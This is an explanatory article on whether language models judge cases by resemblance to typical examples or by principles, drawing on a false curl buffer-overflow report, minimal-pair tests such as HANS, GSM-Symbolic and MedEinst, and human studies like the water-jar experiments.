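# Pattern matching and principled reasoning in language models' expert judgements

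## What does it mean to judge by typical cases instead of principles?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give opinions that people used to seek from specialists, for instance on whether a patient's symptoms are an emergency or whether a program has a security hole. A model can answer such a question by applying the relevant principle, or by giving the answer that would be right for the typical case it resembles. The two methods give the same answer on ordinary cases but different answers on unusual ones, where a model that relies on resemblance will miss exceptions and raise false alarms.

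### A copy that could not overflow

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great many devices and online services depend on it. One of its functions draws 16 random bytes, encodes them as text and copies the text into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory with room for 40 characters. The copying is the job of `strcpy`, a standard function of the C language with a bad reputation. It copies until it reaches the end of the text, whether or not the destination has room. If the text is too long, it spills over into neighbouring memory (a buffer overflow), and attackers can sometimes use the spill to take control of a program.

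On 28 December 2023 a user reported this `strcpy` call to the curl project as a security hole. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, reprint the report beside the code. These are the lines that matter:

```c
if(randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
  return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

The first line compares the length of the text with the size of the buffer. If the text has 40 characters or more, the function exits before copying it. The function therefore copies at most 39 characters, which just fit in the buffer with the zero byte that ends every piece of text in C. The report's warning of an overflow "if the length of the input is not properly checked" is true of `strcpy` in general but irrelevant here, because the code checks the length.

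Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that he read the code three times looking for the reported buffer overflow, then asked the reporter where it was. He closed the report the same afternoon. He saw several signs that a language model had written the reporter's replies, but he wasn't certain. Liu and colleagues treat the report as AI-generated. They were able to get a similar report about the same line by showing the function to models such as Llama 3 and asking whether it had a buffer overflow.

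Two rules could lie behind a judgement about this code.

| The code | "Copying is dangerous" | "Copying without a length check is dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| copies nothing | safe | safe |
| copies without a check | dangerous | dangerous |
| copies after a check | dangerous | safe |

Suppose that out of 100 functions, 60 copy nothing, 37 copy without a check, and 3 copy after a check. If the second rule is right about all 100, the first is right about 97. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would think that whoever used the first rule understood the subject well.

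The second rule is more or less the official name of the flaw. *CWE-120*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, is titled "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input". But that title is shorthand. An overflow happens when a program writes more than the buffer holds, and a missing check is only a good sign that this might happen. Sixteen bytes in this encoding always come to 24 characters, so the curl function would be safe even with the check deleted. A judge who had learned only to look for checks would get the curl function right but the version without the check wrong.

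The function calls another one to do the encoding, and Liu and colleagues stress that a reader who sees only this fragment has to assume that the other one works. They construct a broken version of the encoding function that returns 40 characters with no end marker and gives their length as 20. With that version, the check passes and the copy overflows. curl's real encoding function doesn't do this, but a careful reviewer could still have flagged the code for this reason, and could then have named the assumption that might fail. Stenberg asked the reporter how the text could be longer than the buffer, and never got a sound answer.

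### The terms

A *typical case* has the features that usually accompany a given answer in a model's training examples. Here it is the careless C program that copies text without checking its length. The *principle* is the rule or causal fact that makes an answer correct in both usual and unusual cases. A *surface cue* is a feature, such as a word, a tone or a style of code, that often accompanies an answer but does not make it correct. In the C program, `strcpy` is a surface cue. *Overgeneralisation* means giving the typical case's answer to a case that resembles it but differs in what determines the correct answer.

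Surface cues can help a reviewer decide where to look. A reviewer with an hour to read 10,000 lines should probably start with the `strcpy` calls. The trouble comes when the reviewer also relies on the cue to decide whether the code is vulnerable. curl's developers eventually replaced `strcpy` throughout with their own copying function, which requires the lengths of both the source string and the destination buffer. *no strcpy either* (2025) lists as a minor benefit that chatbots can no longer report `strcpy`, which had been "like a honey pot" for false claims. The 2023 report is also old. By 2026 the quality of the reports reaching curl had risen sharply, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), though *A gold ceremony to remember* (2026) describes one AI-written batch as still "way too eager" to call ordinary bugs vulnerabilities.

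Overgeneralising differs from inventing facts, the subject of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), because a model can describe every line of a program accurately and still misjudge the program. It also differs from widening a study's conclusions in a summary, say from mice to people, because that misreports a source rather than misjudging a case.

### Why examples may not settle the rule

A language model begins as a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then changes the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. This process repeats across more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Later stages of training use example answers written by people, or grades for the model's own answers. Nobody installs a rule about buffers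 at any stage. Training rewards outputs, so two rules that give the same output on every training example earn the same reward, and the data doesn't favour either one.

When several rules fit the training examples, which one a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some rules over others. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens if the learner favours simple rules. Let *f* be the intended rule and *X* the set of training examples. A shortcut is a rule *r* that agrees with *f* on everything in *X* and has a shorter description. If a shortcut exists, a learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits *X* will never pick *f*.

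The smallest example uses strings of zeros and ones. The intended rule accepts any block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. The training set contains every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only these two strings therefore makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Similarly, "copying is dangerous" is shorter than the full rule about buffers and fits the training examples equally well if they include no checked copies. Real networks do not literally search for the shortest description, so the argument shows how a network can learn the wrong rule but not how often this happens.

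The variety of training examples can affect whether a network learns a general rule or a shortcut. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. Given "sun moon moon" and then "cat dog", the right continuation is "dog". In one version of the training data, each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could identify the pattern from the last word of the example without comparing it with the earlier words. Every network scored close to the maximum on new examples of the same kind. When Li and Webb then swapped the words' roles, networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 items failed, while networks with larger vocabularies still completed the patterns correctly. All the networks could have learned the shortcut, but having more words to memorise presumably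 made it less advantageous.

An older experiment shows that a language model can learn a concept without relying on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on between one million and one billion words of text. They then taught each version to classify sentences using labels that fitted both a grammatical rule and a surface rule. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and had "the" before "a" (the surface rule). The test sentences fitted only one of the two rules. Versions trained on little text could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fitted the labels, but they followed the surface rule when both did. The standard RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity. So a model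 that can state a principle, or even apply it when asked to, may still judge by another feature that has usually given the right answer.

### Novices, experts and water jars

People also judge by typical cases. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems. They were to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The undergraduates sorted by the objects in the problem. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. The doctoral students sorted by the physical law needed to solve the problem. Six of the eight paired two problems that look nothing alike but are both solved using conservation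 of energy. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

The researchers wrote 20 new problems for a second study, varying the objects and the laws separately. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. One novice filed two problems under "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy so often, although solving them requires conservation of momentum. This part of the work describes individual sorters, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Mason and Singh later reported findings that contrast with the original ones in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*.

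Experts also use pattern recognition. One physicist whom Chi and colleagues recorded thinking aloud named a candidate law after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. When experts and novices circled the words that mattered for judging a problem's difficulty, the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. The experts started from the same cues but then read on for facts that would confirm or rule out their first guess, such as whether any outside force acts on the objects. The novices almost never mentioned such facts.

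The novices may not have known enough physics, but people in the other classic experiment could easily have used the better method. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes how the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers in 1942 to measure out 100 units of water with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, he gave them one with jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The practised routine works here too (39 less 15 less 6), but adding 15 and 3 is simpler. Most of the practised volunteers used the routine, while people without the practice saw the addition at once. Persisting with a familiar solution when the problem calls for another is known as the Einstellung effect.

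Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested 81 students and found that the more they practised a longer method, the less likely they were to use a shorter one. Luchins had remarked that the amount of practice made no difference. Among students with no practice problems, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it, compared with 22% after one practice problem and 7% after 40. On a later problem that only the short method could solve, 95% of the unpractised students succeeded, compared with 43% of those who had done 40 practice problems.

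Expertise can help people reject a familiar answer when it is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eyes as they looked for the best move in positions that also contained a familiar one. Some experts chose the familiar move and kept looking at it throughout when it was good but not the best, though all of them avoided it when it was a blunder.

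### Counting false alarms

Much of the evidence about language models comes as rates that are easy to confuse. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that a judge flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The *base rate* is the share of all cases examined that are harmful.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 functions, 20 have a real flaw, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer catches 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 harmless functions, which produces 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, a precision of 15.5%. If the base rate were 50%, the reviewer would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, and precision would rise to 90% with no change in the reviewer's skill.

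The share of real flaws a system catches means little without its false positive rate. The system of cooperating models in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) caught all 132 flawed samples in its test, but its false positive rate was 90% for one type of flaw, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. One of those false alarms was on a repaired function with a proper size check, much like curl's.

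We also can't tell from the totals how a judge reasons. Suppose that 98 of the 980 harmless functions copy text after checking its length, and that 18 of the 20 real flaws are unchecked copies. A judge who flags every copy will produce the figures above. A judge who understands overflows well but has a low decision threshold, and so flags code even when a flaw doesn't seem very probable, might produce the same figures. The first judge's false alarms will all be checked copies, while the second's should be concentrated in code whose safety is unclear. To tell the two apart, we have to look at which harmless functions each judge flagged, or show them pairs of functions that differ only in the length check.

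## How can an experiment tell a pattern from a principle?

A model that applies a principle should change its answer when the decisive detail changes and keep it when only surface cues change, while a model that goes by resemblance will often do the opposite. Accuracy on a standard test set doesn't measure either habit, because the cases are unrelated and mostly typical, so the results don't show how the model would have answered the same case with one detail changed.

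Experimenters can tell a pattern from a principle by altering cases. One invented example illustrates the main ways to do this. Dark chocolate can poison a dog because it contains theobromine, a stimulant that dogs break down slowly. White chocolate contains hardly any. The risk of theobromine poisoning depends on the dose relative to the dog's weight, and the word "chocolate" is only a surface cue.

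### Four ways to alter a case

A minimal pair is two cases that look almost the same but differ in the detail that decides the answer. The experimenter writes a case with a known answer, say a 5 kg terrier that has eaten 100 g of dark chocolate, then copies it and replaces "dark" with "white". The judge sees the two cases separately, so that the contrast doesn't reveal the answer. The pair counts as correct only if the judge answers "at risk" for dark chocolate and "not at risk" for white. A judge who reacts to the word "chocolate" will wrongly answer "at risk" for both. MedEinst uses this design for diagnoses, and PrimeVul and TrapEval use it for program code.

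A rewording changes the surface of a case but keeps the decisive detail. The owner of the same terrier might calmly give the weights of the dog and the dark chocolate bar, or might write "HELP!! she ate my WHOLE dark chocolate bar" and give the same weights. The right answer is the same for both messages, so a judge whose answer changes has reacted to the tone. This test isn't enough by itself, because a judge who says "at risk" about every case will pass it.

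Another design removes the familiar answer. An experimenter might ask which ingredient of dark chocolate is most dangerous to dogs, with theobromine, lecithin, vanillin and sugar as the options, and then replace theobromine with "none of these". A judge who knows what theobromine does can reject the other three, but one looking for the most plausible chemical name may choose vanillin. A medical study used this design with the option "None of the other answers". Some judges may avoid such options, so the experimenter should also ask questions of the same difficulty where "none of these" is correct from the start.

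Finally, the experimenter can keep a familiar task and change its rules. Suppose a breed of dog breaks down theobromine as fast as people do but is poisoned by milk. White chocolate, which contains milk, is now dangerous, and dark chocolate made without milk is safe. A judge who can reason from the stated rule will swap the usual answers. The experimenter also needs to ask an easier question, such as whether milk is safe for this breed, to check that the judge has understood the new rule.

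### The arithmetic of pairs

Pair accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which the judge gets both cases right. Suppose every pair has one dangerous case and one harmless one, and a judge ignores the details and says "dangerous" with probability *q*. It gets the dangerous case right with probability *q* and the harmless one with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected accuracy on single cases is always 50%. Its chance of getting both right is *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

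| Judge | Single cases right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| always says "dangerous" | 50% | 0% |
| says "dangerous" nine times in ten, at random | 50% | 9% |
| flips a coin | 50% | 25% |
| gets each case right 90% of the time, independently | 90% | 81% |

The coin scores higher on pairs than the judge who always says "dangerous", but its answers reflect no more knowledge about dogs. The constant judge catches every poisoned dog but raises a false alarm about every dog that is safe. The coin misses half the poisoned dogs and may give a different answer about the same dog tomorrow. A pair accuracy well below the coin's 25% is therefore a sign of a fixed habit, not of knowing less than someone who guesses.

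To identify the habit, we have to sort the wrong pairs by type of error. The judge may have said "dangerous" twice, said "safe" twice, or got both cases the wrong way round. Random guessing would produce each of these errors in about a quarter of all pairs. A judge who overgeneralises from dangerous cases will mostly say "dangerous" twice, but a judge with a very low threshold for saying "dangerous" can make the same errors.

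Judges with the same single-case accuracy can also differ widely in pair accuracy. If a judge gets 80% of single cases right, its pair accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 60% if every error falls in a different pair, and 80% if the errors always come two to a pair.

### Sentences that share their words

One of the best-known experiments of this sort tests a modest skill, deciding whether one sentence implies another. In 2019, models usually learned it from MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) noticed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that a model could do well on these pairs with a shortcut, assuming that the second sentence follows from the first whenever it uses only words from the first. Among the training examples where the second sentence did so, the shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 and the wrong one in only 261. About half of the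 exceptions had "not" or a similar word only in the first sentence, so a model could handle them by learning another shortcut about negation.

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply it, so the shortcut fails there. To build the HANS dataset, McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and filled each one in 1,000 ways. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half. Some templates tested narrower versions of the shortcut. For instance, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the complete clause "the artist slept" but doesn't imply that the artist slept.

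BERT, then one of the best models, scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On the three parts of HANS where the second sentence did follow, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the three parts where it didn't follow, BERT scored 16%, 4% and 16%, when guessing would have given 50%. These scores show that BERT nearly always answered "follows", which the average of all six parts hides because, at 55%, it is close to what guessing would give. If we matched each sentence that follows with one that doesn't, BERT could get both answers right in at most 12% of the pairs. On passive sentences like the one about the judge, it answered "follows" every time, so it was right only when the shortcut worked.

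A lack of grammatical knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because the same version of BERT had done well on tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object. As with the versions of RoBERTa that Warstadt and colleagues trained, having access to a feature did not mean relying on it.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, and it scored 100% on all six parts. But when they left the passive sentences that break the shortcut out of the extra examples and kept the ones that obey it, BERT got every one of the missing kind wrong. When they did the reverse, it again got every one of the missing kind wrong. It had apparently learned which answer goes with a passive sentence rather than what the sentence means. Good results on pairs are therefore stronger evidence that a model has learned the principle when it wasn't trained on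 pairs of that kind.

A later model, GPT-5 (2025), handled a related task almost perfectly. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports a test of the model on 256 classic syllogisms, arguments whose validity depends on their form, not their subject. GPT-5 made the right decision on 255 of them when they used ordinary words and on all 256 when long random strings replaced the words, so the wording made almost no difference to its decisions. Its explanations were less reliable, since it drew a wrong diagram of the argument in 16 of the 255 correct cases.

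### Adding in base nine

The sum 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 and 62 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The procedure is the same, but people use base 10 far more often, including on web pages. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks that each had a similar pair of versions, one with the usual rules and one with changed rules. They expected a model with a general method to do about equally well on both.

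They gave the tasks to GPT-4 and three other models of the time. For each task they added an easier question to check that the model had understood the change. In base 9, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one. These are some of GPT-4's results when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules | Easier check under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| add two-digit numbers | 98% (base 10) | 39% (base 9) | 90% |
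| say whether a chess opening is legal | 88% | 54% (knights and bishops start in each other's places) | 100% |
| work out what a program does | 74% | 25% (lists count from 1, not 0) | 91% |
| complete a set in the card game SET | 100% | 61% (one matching rule reversed) | 96% |
| say whether a conclusion follows | 99% | 83% (premises contradict common sense) | 97% |

The chess result is especially bad because half of the openings were legal, so 54% is close to guessing. GPT-4 could always identify the new positions of the knights and bishops, but it couldn't use them to judge whether an opening was legal.

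Results in other bases suggest that familiarity mattered more than difficulty. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use. In the rarer bases 9 and 11, it got 23% and 38%. Yet adding in base 9 is hardly more difficult than adding in base 8, and base 9 is closer to base 10.

Wu and colleagues conclude, however, that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, to different degrees. On most tasks, GPT-4 did better than chance under the changed rules. Its accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. It could largely follow the procedure after seeing it demonstrated, though it still fell short of its near-perfect score in base 10.

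### Kiwis that do not matter

With school mathematics problems, researchers can change a question's surface thousands of times without writing each version by hand. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 word problems from the popular test set GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. New numbers change the answer but not the steps that lead to it.

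Most of the 25 models scored somewhat lower on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to 79% and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82%, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

The researchers got a much larger effect by adding a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Their training data presumably included many problems in which a remark like this called for a subtraction.

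With such clauses, Phi-3-mini fell from 81% to 18%, GPT-4o from 95% to 63%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, from 93% to 77%. Showing Llama3-8B and Phi-3-mini eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these failures as evidence that the models' reasoning was closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic. People still commonly cite the paper, as the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes, but its scores are for models from 2024, and the strongest of those were far less easily misled than the weakest.

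### How consistent are the models of 2026?

The best models of late 2026 rarely get an easy question wrong, so finding their weak points takes repeated questioning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote three variants of each question, changing names, order or layout but not the skill required, which made 136 families of four, or 544 questions. They asked 18 models every question six times.

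Their strict measure is the probability that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in total. If a model got a version right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C counts the ways of choosing four. Six correct answers give a probability of 1, but five give only 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the four versions' probabilities.

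The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries. On the strict measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The five models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time.

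Most of the errors are weak evidence of whether a model applies principles. About 73% of wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. A model that counts five mugs when there are six might still apply the right rule to its wrong count. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

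The relevant errors are those in which a model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or by accepting a false premise. These made up 8% of wrong answers. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers in 58,752 tries, so such errors were less than 1% of all answers. Another AI model classified the errors, so the classification is approximate, though a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, which include following rules for symbols regardless of their meaning, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% even on the strict measure.

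These scores don't measure how often models err in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the set is harder for models than ordinary easy questions. But the questions need no expertise, and overgeneralisation could be more common where only a specialist would know the exception. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

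### What else could change the answer?

A model may fail an altered case because it relied on resemblance or because of the alteration itself, which can make the case harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Their comprehension checks show that GPT-4 had not misread the instructions, and comparing base 8 with base 9 helps separate the effect of difficulty from that of rarity.

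With word problems, larger numbers in the new versions might explain a drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations of one version of Gemma2-9b and found 98.9% of them correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. Over a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two percentage points, but the model's score fell by eight. However, when *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reproduced the test, the same model's score fell by only about three points, from 86% to 83%. Calculation errors could account for much of that smaller drop.

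The best control for difficulty is an edit of the same size that should make no difference. If a remark about the weather lowers the score as much as a remark about small kiwis, then the extra length caused the drop, not the temptation to subtract. When the test is already hard, the experimenter should also measure how much each model's own accuracy falls. *A2RBench* (2026) does this with abstract puzzles by subtracting the accuracy after a change of symbols from the accuracy before it. GPT-5 solved only 38% of one set of 108 puzzles, so a low score after the change would not mean much on its own.

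An altered case can also be ambiguous. If the question about the terrier had been "Is the dog in danger?", a vet could reasonably have said yes about white chocolate, because that much fat can make a small dog ill. Some of Apple's problems are similarly ambiguous. In one, the task is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, which ignores the donation, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful reader might have done the same, since people usually mention a fact because it matters, though mistakes on the kiwi problem are harder to excuse.

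To catch ambiguous cases and mistakes in the answer key, researchers can have people solve the cases without seeing the intended answers, then discard any case where the solvers dispute the answer. This can remove a large share of the questions. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families of questions left after testing them on people, then threw out 115 because of ambiguity, faulty variants, wrong answers in the key or problems with automatic grading. A later check of the models' wrong answers found that only about 3% were possibly correct or defensible. Test sets that have had no such audit may well contain many bad items.

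Chance is another explanation for a changed answer, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Researchers can measure its effect by repeating the unaltered question. Suppose a model changes its answer 6% of the time when it gets exactly the same question twice, and 8% of the time when the names change. Only two of those eight percentage points can be due to the names.

Apple's researchers mostly avoided that kind of randomness by making each model choose its most probable next word, but they still had only 100 original problems. A model with a true accuracy of 87% will usually score between 80% and 94% on a set of that size. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that several of the reported differences were not statistically significant. In a revised version of their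 paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from the critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They reply that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so there should be no variation to describe statistically.

That is a fair description of an ideal reasoner, but a model can fall short of it through occasional slips, which are not evidence of matching to typical cases. At least one of the reported drops also seems to be an error. The original paper reports that Gemma-7b fell from 50% to 26%, but in the reproduction in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* it scored 48% on both versions. The original paper also lists exactly the same score on the new versions for another variant of Gemma-7b, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. But GPT-4o's 32-point drop on questions with irrelevant clauses is far too large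 to be chance.

People may fail the same items, so several of these studies tested people too. On HANS, crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers found the sentences hard, but they did about equally well when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%), whereas nearly all of BERT's errors went one way. The direction of the errors is more informative here than the totals, because it shows that the crowd workers were not using BERT's shortcut. Wu and colleagues did not test people and only conjecture that people could adapt to the changed rules with enough time.

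Kelly and colleagues found that people were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was hard for the models. The models were about as inconsistent on the questions whose original version all four human testers had solved as they were overall. But people also fell for familiar answers. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four testers named a real treaty.

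If people fail an item in the same way as a model, the item may be unfair, or people may be using the same shortcut, as Luchins's volunteers did in his water jar problems. Neither would make the model's answer principled. For expert judgements, the useful comparison is with specialists who have time to think, not with crowd workers like those in the HANS experiment, who spent about nine seconds on each example.

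## Do models diagnose the typical patient or the one described?

Language models from 2025 often repeated a diagnosis after researchers had replaced the fact that supported it. In the largest test of this, GPT-5 got both versions of a case right in only 16% of pairs. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because many of the cases were borderline and no doctors took the test for comparison. On a smaller test that doctors did take, the best models' scores rose from well below the doctors' to about equal in roughly a year.

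### A collapsed lung or a blood clot?

A 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast pulse and low blood oxygen. He smokes, and both he and a relative have had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The intended diagnosis is another pneumothorax. A second version of the case changes only the sentence about the man's own history. Instead of a pneumothorax, he has had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the intended diagnosis is now a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

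*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered "pneumothorax" both times. Its test, named after the Einstellung effect, has 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. The original cases come from *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), a set of about 1.3 million simulated patients. The program that generated these patients gave each one a disease, then drew symptoms and medical history at random according to how often they accompany that disease.

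A language model altered each case. It received lists of the typical symptoms of the patient's disease and of its closest competitor, and picked the one phrase in the case that fitted the first list but not the second. It then chose a finding of similar importance from the competitor's list and rewrote the sentence containing the phrase to report that finding, leaving the rest of the case unchanged. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the result, and Chen and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of the models accepted the new diagnosis.

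Four physicians, each with more than eight years of experience, checked a random sample of 1,500 pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether both cases were clinically plausible and whether the edit was minimal. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs passed. That figure can't be the share that passed all seven questions, because the pass rate on one question was only 94.3%, but the physicians evidently objected to few pairs. They agreed with each other well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

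### How often did GPT-5 keep the old diagnosis?

Chen and colleagues call the original version of a case the control case. Let *N* be the number of pairs, and *C* the number in which the model gets the control case right. Among those *C* pairs, let *B* be the number in which it also gets the altered case right, and *R* the number in which it repeats the control case's diagnosis. The test has three measures:

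- baseline accuracy = *C* / *N*
- robust accuracy = *B* / *N*, which is the same thing as pair accuracy
- bias trap rate = *R* / *C*

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a robust accuracy of 15.78% and a trap rate of 51.87%. The trap rate covers only pairs in which the model got the control case right, so GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis in 28.2% of all pairs (0.5430 × 0.5187).

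| What GPT-5 did | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| got the control case wrong | 45.7% |
| got the control case right, then repeated its diagnosis | 28.2% |
| got both cases right | 15.8% |
| got the control case right, then gave some other wrong diagnosis | about 10.4% |

A judge could reach a trap rate near 50% without any fixed habit, by narrowing each case down to the two competing diseases and picking one at random. Such a judge would repeat the old diagnosis after half of the control cases it got right, and switch to the correct one after the other half. But GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis almost twice as often as it switched to the correct one, so its errors do lean towards the original disease.

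In more than 35% of the errors that Chen and colleagues analysed, GPT-5's explanation never mentioned the decisive fact. In 43% it mentioned the fact but gave it little weight, and in 22% it explained the fact away, sometimes with an invented mechanism. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these categories, and human experts checked a subset. The errors where it never mentioned the fact are the best evidence that the model went by overall resemblance. A model that mentions the blood clot and still rates a collapsed lung as more likely may just have weighed the evidence differently from whoever wrote the answer key.

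### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models have learned the usual links between symptoms and diseases so well that they overlook evidence against them, which the paper calls "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy of the 15 models tested, and both had trap rates above 50%. But the other results fit the claim poorly. The last column below divides robust accuracy by baseline accuracy. This gives the share of cases a model also got right when they were altered, out of those it got right in the control version.

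| Model (all from 2025) | Control case right | Trap rate | Altered case right, if control case right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Baichuan-M2 (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21% |

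Qwen3 offers the cleanest comparison because it comes in several sizes. The smallest version tested, with 14 billion parameters, had a trap rate of 54%, compared with 43% for both the 32-billion and 235-billion versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models of its time, had one of the lowest trap rates. Baichuan-M2, a much smaller model built for medicine, had the highest.

Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate of all 15 models, but it got both cases right in only 3.2% of pairs. A model whose answers are scattered over many diseases will seldom give the same answer twice, so a low trap rate doesn't necessarily mean careful reasoning. Across all 15 models, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is about 0.5, but weak models account for much of it. Without Lingshu-7B and another small medical model, which got fewer than 15% of control cases right, the correlation drops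 to about 0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models.

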